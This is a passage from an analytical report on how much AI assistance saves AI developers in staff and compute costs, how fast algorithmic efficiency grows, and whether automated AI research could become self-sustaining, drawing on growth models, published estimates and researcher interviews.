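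The results for researchers 1 and 3 are higher than their own whole-project estimates of 1.5 and 8 to 11. The gains probably overlap, or other steps limit the overall speed-up. An estimator can leave experiment time unchanged in a low case and reduce it by a quarter or a third in a central case, as researchers 1 and 5 suggest. Tenfold savings in experiment time belong only in a high case, because no published trial has shown them.

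## Working out how much money AI assistance could save

A project that finishes sooner doesn't always cost less. Staff on monthly salaries cost a third less if they finish in six months instead of nine, but a training run that takes 400 million chip-hours costs the same however fast its engineers write code. Anyone estimating the savings therefore has to identify which cost falls, then subtract the cost of the AI, which at OpenAI grew from almost nothing to a large fraction of a salary within a year.

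### Four ways to save

AI assistance can save on salaries by reducing the staff work behind each result. It can also save chip-hours by preventing wasted experiments, making code run faster on the same chips, or helping find algorithms that need less compute.

The best-documented case of AI saving staff work at a frontier company is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had cut the time needed to optimise a kernel, a small program that does one heavily used calculation on a chip, from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Three weeks of an expert's work costs about $19,000 at the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues used as median pay. The drop in questions to one of OpenAI's internal support channels suggests a smaller saving spread over many more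 people, but OpenAI hasn't said how many hours this saved.

OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The company used roughly $4.5 billion of research compute outside final training runs. If AI assistance had helped it avoid 5% of that, it would have saved $225 million, enough to pay nearly 700 researchers $330,000 each.

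There is little evidence that AI prevents such waste. OpenAI's researchers increasingly use agents to monitor training runs. If a job on 1,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour fails at midnight, an agent that stops it then, rather than leaving it for someone to find eight hours later, saves $16,000. But no company seems to have published how many chip-hours its agents save this way, or how many they use on experiments that a person would not have bothered to run.

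AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million, and a 1% cut to a run of that size would save about $5 million. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

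Newer models are better at this work, as Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a test program shows. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where results are easy to check, as speed is. But using the chips more fully can speed up a program only until they reach their peak speed.

Better algorithms have no such obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. AI was little help with research for most of that period, so people probably found most of the improvements. No frontier developer seems to have published both a training method that AI discovered and the amount of compute it saved. The nearest evidence is METR's very uncertain judgement that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

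### What the agents cost

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices the company charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million at the 90th percentile.

At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost about 45% as much as a researcher paid $330,000 a year, and the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost as much as five such researchers. The pay figure is from 2024 and is probably too low for frontier companies now, so agents may cost somewhat less relative to staff than this comparison suggests.

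A budget should be based on the average rather than the median, and a few heavy users can raise the average a lot. Suppose half of the researchers used no agents, the next 40% used exactly $600 a day and the top 10% used exactly $7,000. The average would be $940 a day, or $235,000 a year. This is the lowest average that fits OpenAI's figures, so the true average must be higher.

OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, though. It pays for the chip time they use, and it hasn't published that cost. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the difference. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and The Tribune reports $17 billion for the third quarter, which leaves about $16 billion for the first half. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers in that half, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At the same ratio,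 agent time worth $235,000 at list prices would cost OpenAI about $35,000.

That lower figure applies only if OpenAI has chips to spare. If agents use chips that could have served customers, OpenAI loses what those customers would have paid, and the true cost could approach the list price. An outside laboratory that buys its agents from OpenAI or Anthropic pays close to list price unless it negotiates a discount.

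The cost of AI assistance also depends on how people set up their agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a software developer, Steinberger, whose 100 agents cost $13,000 each in a month. With an optimised setup, the same work would have cost about $3,000 per agent. According to the article, flat-rate subscriptions cover far less use than this, so multiplying a subscription price by the number of staff will give much too low an estimate.

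Other companies have found their AI bills hard to control. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped its employees' spending. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks. Both companies set these limits even though the price of AI was falling. An index that ITPro cites dropped from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September.

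At OpenAI, spending has risen much faster than prices have fallen. The chart Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily use rising from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. According to an October summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the recent trend is a doubling about every month. Three more doublings after mid-August would have brought the median to $4,800 a day by mid-November, or $1.2 million a year.

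Growth that fast can't last long. If the median researcher's use started at $600 a day and doubled every month, a year's use would cost about $51 million. For 1,000 researchers, that is $51 billion at list prices, about as much as OpenAI has committed to spending on all its compute in 2026. Even so, $150,000 is not a reliable estimate of a stable annual cost, because it is one month's rate multiplied by twelve.

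Agents can be worth their cost even if they don't reduce spending on salaries. If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute still goes to research, the company spends about $5 million a year on research compute for each employee at its third-quarter rate. Agents that cost $235,000 per employee would pay for themselves by making that compute 5% more productive.

### Savings in a budget of 100

A hypothetical annual research budget shows how much more a developer can save on compute than on staff. The budget is 100 units, with 20 for staff and 80 for compute. This staff share is within the range estimated earlier at rental prices. Of the compute, 8 units go to final training runs and 72 to experiments, about the same split as at OpenAI in 2024. The next table shows what each improvement would save on its own.

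| Improvement | Effect on the budget | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much staff work per result | Staff cost falls from 20 to 10 | 10 |
| A quarter less compute spent on experiments | Experiment compute falls from 72 to 54 | 18 |
| All code runs 1.2 times as fast | Compute falls from 80 to 67 | 13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples | Compute falls from 80 to 27 | 53 |

Out of a budget of 100, even AI that did all of the staff's work for free would save only 20, much less than the tripling of algorithmic efficiency would. The separate savings add up to about 95, but together the improvements would save only 73, reducing the budget to 27, because faster code saves less once there is less to compute.

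The cost of agents could use up most of the 10 saved on staff. With half the staff left and agents costing $235,000 for every $330,000 of pay, the agents cost 7 and the net saving is 3. At 15% of list price, they cost about 1 and the net saving is 9. If every remaining researcher used agents as much as OpenAI's 90th percentile, the agents would cost 53 at list price, and the budget would grow by 43. A company would accept that only if the agents also saved compute or produced better research.

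The saving of 53 from better algorithms depends on two strong assumptions: that the developer still wants a model of the same capability, and that all of its compute shrinks along with the final run. Some experiments would shrink, such as a full rehearsal of the final run, but checking that a new data-loading program works takes about as much compute whatever the training method. If only the final runs became cheaper, tripling efficiency would save about 5 instead of 53.

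AI also isn't responsible for the whole gain, since algorithms were improving before it could help. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If efficiency would have tripled in a year without AI, then at 1.8 times the pace it would rise by a factor of 3^1.8, or 7.2. A model that needed 80 units of compute at the start of the year would need 11 at the end, instead of 27 without AI. AI would therefore account for 16 of the 69 units saved. METR measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency, so the 16 units illustrate the method and aren't an estimate for any company.

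### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

The threefold gain in the example matches the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on 230 language models and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had fallen about 2.8-fold a year. From 2012 to 2023, that compounds to a factor of about 22,000. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true gain could be about ten times smaller, because developers with more compute also tend to have better methods, and the statistical model can fail to separate their effects.

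*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested known improvements directly and extrapolated the results to larger models. It could account for a gain of 2.1 times a year over the same period.

Better training data can save as much compute as a better algorithm. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models that paired published designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year, rather than the 44 that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han expected to miss part of the progress at frontier companies because they tested only public methods, at small scale and on easy benchmarks.

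Estimates based on broader measures of capability are higher. One using the Epoch Capabilities Index gives about 6 times a year. Aaron Scher, who studied how cheaply later models catch up with earlier ones, got 16 to 60 times. Catching up can be much cheaper than leading, partly because of distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT using 3% of its training compute. Only followers can save this way, because someone had to train BERT first.

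Anson Ho reviews such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Their error bars range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Few of the models have known training compute, and none of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training. Ho's own guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which don't look that different. The two models came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient.

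The last column of the table shows how much of the 80 units of compute in the invented budget would be left after a year at each rate.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures | Compute left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Public pre-training designs and data, tested on small models | 51 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Known pre-training improvements, extrapolated to larger scale | 38 |
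| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Pre-training, from a statistical model of past results | 28 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 | Training compute for the same overall benchmark score | 13 |
| Ho's guess | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training | 8 (40 to 2) |
| Scher | 16 to 60 | Catching up with an earlier model's capability | 5 to 1 |

For a developer with a fixed target, the choice among the higher estimates matters little. A threefold gain saves 53 of the 80 units, and a sixtyfold gain saves only 25 more. Moving from a gain of 1.6 to one of 3 saves about as much as moving from 3 to 60. Tadepalli pooled four estimates at about 2.5 times a year, which would leave 32 units. That is a reasonable central case for pre-training. An estimate for a follower that can copy a leading model should also include a much higher case.

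Higher spending on data offsets part of the savings on compute. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. If a developer cuts its compute bill by 53 but spends 15 more on data to do so, it saves 38. AI could also lower the cost of finding good data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, noted that automated researchers could test many improvements to data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

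### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from algorithmic progress depend heavily on how much compute a developer uses, so a single rate of progress can't describe the gains for every developer.

The researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, the method for adjusting the model's parameters. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same training quality. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even after adding generous estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers got less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

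Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

The other improvement whose benefit grew with scale was a better division of compute between model size and training data. Developers had been following a 2020 recipe called Kaplan scaling, which put too much of any extra compute into larger models. A 2022 recipe called Chinchilla increased model size and training data in equal proportion, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. All the improvements whose benefit stayed constant with scale gave a combined gain of only 2.6 times.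 Multiplying these two gains by the transformer's gives about 3,400, and the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at about 7 times, or 20% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% for Gundlach and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is about extrapolation. The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that their projections extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute they tested. The finding that some gains grow with scale is better supported than the figure of 352.

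If efficiency gains do depend on scale, an estimate from frontier models will overstate the savings on a small model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved only about 20-fold over ten years for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, less than hardware improved over a similar period. A frontier company's training costs might fall by two-thirds each year, but a university that trains small models should not expect the same.

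Past rates may also overstate how many new ideas researchers were finding. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at today's scale and 20 at next year's. A developer that trains a larger model next year will find that the method's efficiency advantage over the old one has doubled, without any new invention. If the developer trains at the same scale to save money, it won't get that gain.

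Methods of this kind are also expensive to find, because their benefits may appear only in large experiments. An AI assistant that cuts costs by replacing large experiments with small ones could therefore discard the methods that would have saved the most money.

### Why frontier budgets still rise

From 2016 to 2023, the cost of the largest final training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly doubled or tripled each year. If developers had kept making models of the same capability, their costs would have fallen. Instead, they used the better algorithms to train more capable models, and they also bought more chips.

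A developer with competitors has good reason to do this. In the invented budget, tripling efficiency lets the developer make the same model with 27 units of compute. But if it keeps using 80, it can make a model that would have needed 240 under the old methods. If a rival does this and the developer doesn't, the rival will have the better model, and customers may switch to it. A developer that reinvests its savings therefore gains far more from a sixtyfold improvement than from a threefold one, since its 80 units become equivalent to 4,800 rather than 240.

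More capable models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their economic models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was well above the $9.9 billion it spent on compute. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Prices for using the models show the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looked only at open models, whose prices depend less on how much competition a developer faces, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. It estimated that algorithmic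 efficiency improved by a factor of about 3 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

If research agents followed those trends, work that costs $600 today would cost $60 to $120 a year from now with a model of today's ability, but it could cost $1,800 or more with the best model available by then. OpenAI's researchers could keep their agent bills down by staying with older models, but their use of agents has risen steeply.

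Labs also reinvest what they save on staff. Anthropic, for example, kept hiring rapidly as Claude took on more of its research. OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for the chips that the Astra restrictions freed, and they would probably reuse time and chips saved by AI just as quickly.

Spending is more likely to fall when a developer needs only a fixed level of capability. A company that needs a model to sort its invoices, for example, has no reason to train a far more capable one when training gets cheaper.

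An estimator could instead count the cost a frontier developer avoided, but this can show a saving even when spending hasn't fallen. In the invented budget, the developer spends 80 on compute and gets a model that would once have needed 240, so the avoided cost is 160. The developer had only 100 to spend in total, though, and could not have bought that model under the old methods. It got a better model for the same compute bill.

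## Judging whether faster research would feed on itself

A developer that puts its savings into a more capable model also gets a better research assistant, which could speed up the next improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists now treat this as an open question, because progress could slow even with AI doing all the research if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

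Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish automation from self-sustaining acceleration. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. A company could automate its research without ever reaching self-sustaining acceleration.

### A growth model for research

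Most analyses start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is:

improvement in A per month = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes improvements arrive only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency lowers its percentage growth rate by about 24%.

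A company that relies on people therefore has to keep hiring just to maintain steady growth. In the model, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency λ/β times. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers. So if AI supplies all the labour, L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of efficiency becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1.

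Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and progress speeds up. Each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last, so the next two take 5.2 and 4.5 months. If β is 0.86, then r is 0.7 and progress slows. Each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so the next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months.

The accelerating case can't continue forever, because the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula fits infinitely many of them into 46 months. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), points out that growth of this kind usually meets limits long before that and flattens into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where those limits are for AI research. If r is above 1, progress would accelerate for a while, but the value of r doesn't determine how far it would go.

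### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Ho and Whitfill did this for three areas of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The table gives two of these estimates and two others that Tadepalli collected, one from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and one from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

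| Area | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The range for Ho and Whitfill's third area, 0.38 to 2.71, is compatible with either rapid acceleration or a quick slowdown.

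The data behind these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each area. This leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields and distorts r if those fields grew at a different rate.

A more serious problem, which Chan and colleagues discuss, is that chips became more plentiful over the same years. Some of the improvement attributed to researchers in the estimates may have come from larger experiments, or from methods that work well only in large models. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, as the question assumes, than it was historically.

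Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out progress in post-training and in the software that lets models use tools. They also measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models.

### From r to a tenfold pace

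Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. Growth is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when efficiency has risen roughly 370-fold. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current rate, those 8.5 doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

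The result depends on AI doing all the research, r staying at its historical level, and neither chips nor data becoming scarce. It also depends on each efficiency gain increasing the AI workforce proportionally. This assumption is reasonable for gains that make models cheaper to run, but Chan and colleagues call it questionable for gains that make models more capable.

The 17-month figure is also sensitive to the starting speed. A doubling every 4.5 months is a gain of about 6 times a year, which is towards the high end of the published estimates. With the older estimate of 2.8 times a year, the first doubling takes about eight months and reaching the tenfold pace takes about two and a half years.

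The value of r alone doesn't determine the speed either. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes improvements arrive 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and varies λ and β.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace | Efficiency gain by then |
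|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 76% | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.4 | 89% | About 3 years | Nearly a millionfold |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% | About 2.6 years | 100,000-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 120% | Never | None large enough |

The first two rows have the same r, but the second takes twice as long and needs a far larger improvement in algorithms. Nobody has shown that a millionfold improvement is possible. The 17-month figure is therefore better treated as a fast case than a central estimate.

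The calculation could underestimate the pace of research because it starts from today's pace, while full automation might produce an immediate jump by adding a huge number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. That works out to 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. OpenAI could reach that number only by taking all the chips that generate those tokens away from its customers, and that many researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments.

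### The 15% threshold

AI doesn't have to do all the research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also applies while people still do much of the work. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × research effort gained per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

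They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and experiment chips, have each roughly tripled every year. They set the last number at about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between models' scores and their training compute, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The condition then holds if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

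The same threshold follows from a simpler argument. If research effort triples in a year and better algorithms add 7 points, each point required roughly 15% more effort (17% if compounded). The process can continue without new staff or chips only if each point raises research effort by as much as was needed to achieve it.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the productivity gains Anthropic's models seem to have delivered. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers surveyed for the April 2026 system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said Claude made them 4 times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

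The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. The survey also concerned the engineers' own work, while research effort includes experiment chips, whose number Claude doesn't increase. And the calculation combines a survey about one model with the score of another.

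But an average since early 2025 could hide a recent increase. Anthropic's staff reported in October that their productivity gain had doubled within a few months. That would meet the 15% threshold only if the gain doubled over a rise of no more than 4.5 points, which takes about two months at the 29 points a year that METR measured. The staff reports fall not far short of this, though METR considers them very weak evidence.

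The threshold is uncertain too. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Threshold per point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.1 times a year | 23% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 6 times a year | 9% |
| r is 1.26, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision | 12% |
| r is 1.89, their estimate for language models | 8% |

With the highest estimate of r, the 9% would already be enough. The comparison isn't exact, because Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers as effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also counted chips.

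Observed progress gives some reason to prefer a threshold near 15%. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which should add 9 to 10 points a year. Adding 7 points from algorithms gives 16 to 17, close to the 15 points a year that Anthropic's models were gaining before October 2025. If algorithmic efficiency had grown by a factor of 6 a year, the total would have been above 20.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't rely on surveys. They cite evidence that one point makes a given amount of AI labour about 15% to 30% more effective. If a company divides its budget efficiently, each point raises its research effort by that percentage times AI labour's share of research spending. Even at 30%, AI labour would have to account for half of research spending for each point to add 15%. If agents account for 7%, as in one version of the invented budget, each point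 adds only 1% to 2%. The 15% to 30% range comes from combining two older studies of different tasks, so it could be far off.

Each of these checks indicates that the loop was probably not self-sustaining during most of 2025 and 2026. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their conclusion isn't independent evidence. A company could provide much better evidence by publishing how it divides its research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

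### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The Jones model treats research labour as a single quantity, so a large enough crowd of beginners could replace any expert. Tadepalli gives the example that some number of first-year computer science students would, in this model, do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model avoids this by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be split among more and more tasks. Progress keeps speeding itself up only if both improve fast enough.

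For efficiency, the measure corresponding to r is 1.07. Tadepalli estimated that the compute needed for a fixed task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research labour has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Ideas are therefore getting harder to find almost exactly as fast as the compute needed to run AI is falling.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to observe, so Tadepalli inferred its growth from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more training compute, the measure for capability is 3.45, well above 1.

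Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. As Tadepalli stresses, the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates.

Of the inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

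The estimate for capability is less reliable than its size might suggest. METR's test tasks are well specified, whereas a laboratory may have many more long, open-ended problems. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for task lengths, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over only 30% of the remaining work. The model also leaves out the chips used for experiments, and it can represent AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

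A return just above 1 would also be much less dramatic than "explosion" suggests. In the simpler Jones model with λ = 1 and r = 1.07, if the first doubling takes nine months, which matches Tadepalli's rate, the pace of progress would take about 15 years and 50 doublings to rise tenfold. Progress would be accelerating by itself, but an outside observer might not notice for years.

### Whether chips or data would stop the loop

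A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent a large acceleration even if r is well above 1. For example, if research labor and chips have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, research can speed up at most fivefold.

Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, but Chan and colleagues note that these algorithms also raise the effective size of frontier training runs. The saving therefore helps only if small experiments remain informative about those larger runs, and nobody has established whether they do.

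The compute available for final training runs could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. However many ideas AI produced, models wouldn't improve without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that past gains did depend heavily on scale. But developers were buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large models. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them. This is plausible, but no frontier company has had to try it.

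Data might limit progress before chips do. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Some improvements to data, such as filtering out poor text, also work only once.

Developers have partly avoided the shortage of data in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning. AI research shares some of those fields' advantages, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In a field like biology, the model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. The shortage is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it everywhere.

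### Gains that don't carry over

AI could become much better at improving one part of a training program without speeding up the whole program nearly as much. By Amdahl's law, if that part uses half of the compute, even a hundredfold improvement makes training only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI can also improve the other parts.

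AI may also use up the improvements within its reach. In a model that Cunningham and colleagues cite, research is like picking apples from a tree, and AI can reach only those below a certain height. A large AI workforce picks the low apples quickly and then contributes little. A newer AI system might reach higher, so the outcome depends on whether the low apples are enough to produce one.

Progress could also be narrow in a way that affects users more than developers. AI might accelerate progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, including many of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its judgement in less defined work improves slowly. The index would then show self-sustaining acceleration, but most businesses would see much less of it. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. They also note that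 a narrow system could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which might quickly make progress broad.

### Limits of finance and power

By definition, a self-sustaining acceleration needs no additional chips, so a shortage of money or electricity can't directly prevent one. Such a shortage would still slow overall progress, because much of it has come from buying more computing power.

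Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, into three parts. Each year chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, developers have spent about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year. To make up the difference, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year, which is about 1.8 times the current pace on a log scale. METR's figures imply that AI has already raised the overall pace at Anthropic by a similar factor, but that happened while the company's chip budget was growing very fast.

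Spending can't keep rising at this rate for long. If OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.5-fold a year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2031. Cunningham and colleagues call this running "out of GDP". Revenue from better models could keep paying for more chips only if the rest of the economy grew or shifted its spending quickly enough.

Local opposition is already restricting new data centres. In the first three months of 2026, developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 projects because of it, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion. That is small compared with the industry's planned spending, so for now opposition seems likely to delay construction rather than halt it.

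### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this feedback loop in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although technical reasons to doubt explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

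The participants raised many of the same limits as the economists. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between choosing research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected choosing to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One PhD student argued that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, while models tend to learn what is typical.

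A participant from a frontier company thought the important step would be a model that can evaluate its own answers. Human time, now a major constraint on progress, would then "drop out". In the models above, AI would no longer have to wait for people's judgement, so capability would stop being the limit and chips would matter more.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company researchers see new models earlier and have watched past objections fail. They may also have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers want to impress investors. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards criticism and that discussing an intelligence explosion can harm a researcher's reputation. Neither group's opinion is therefore a neutral guide to the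 evidence.

The sample is also small and selective, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews predate the 2026 models, and some participants named 40-hour tasks as a milestone. In system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, AI now outperforms people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fails at complex debugging. This is evidence of progress in carrying out research, but weaker evidence about choosing what to research.

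### Forecasts and targets

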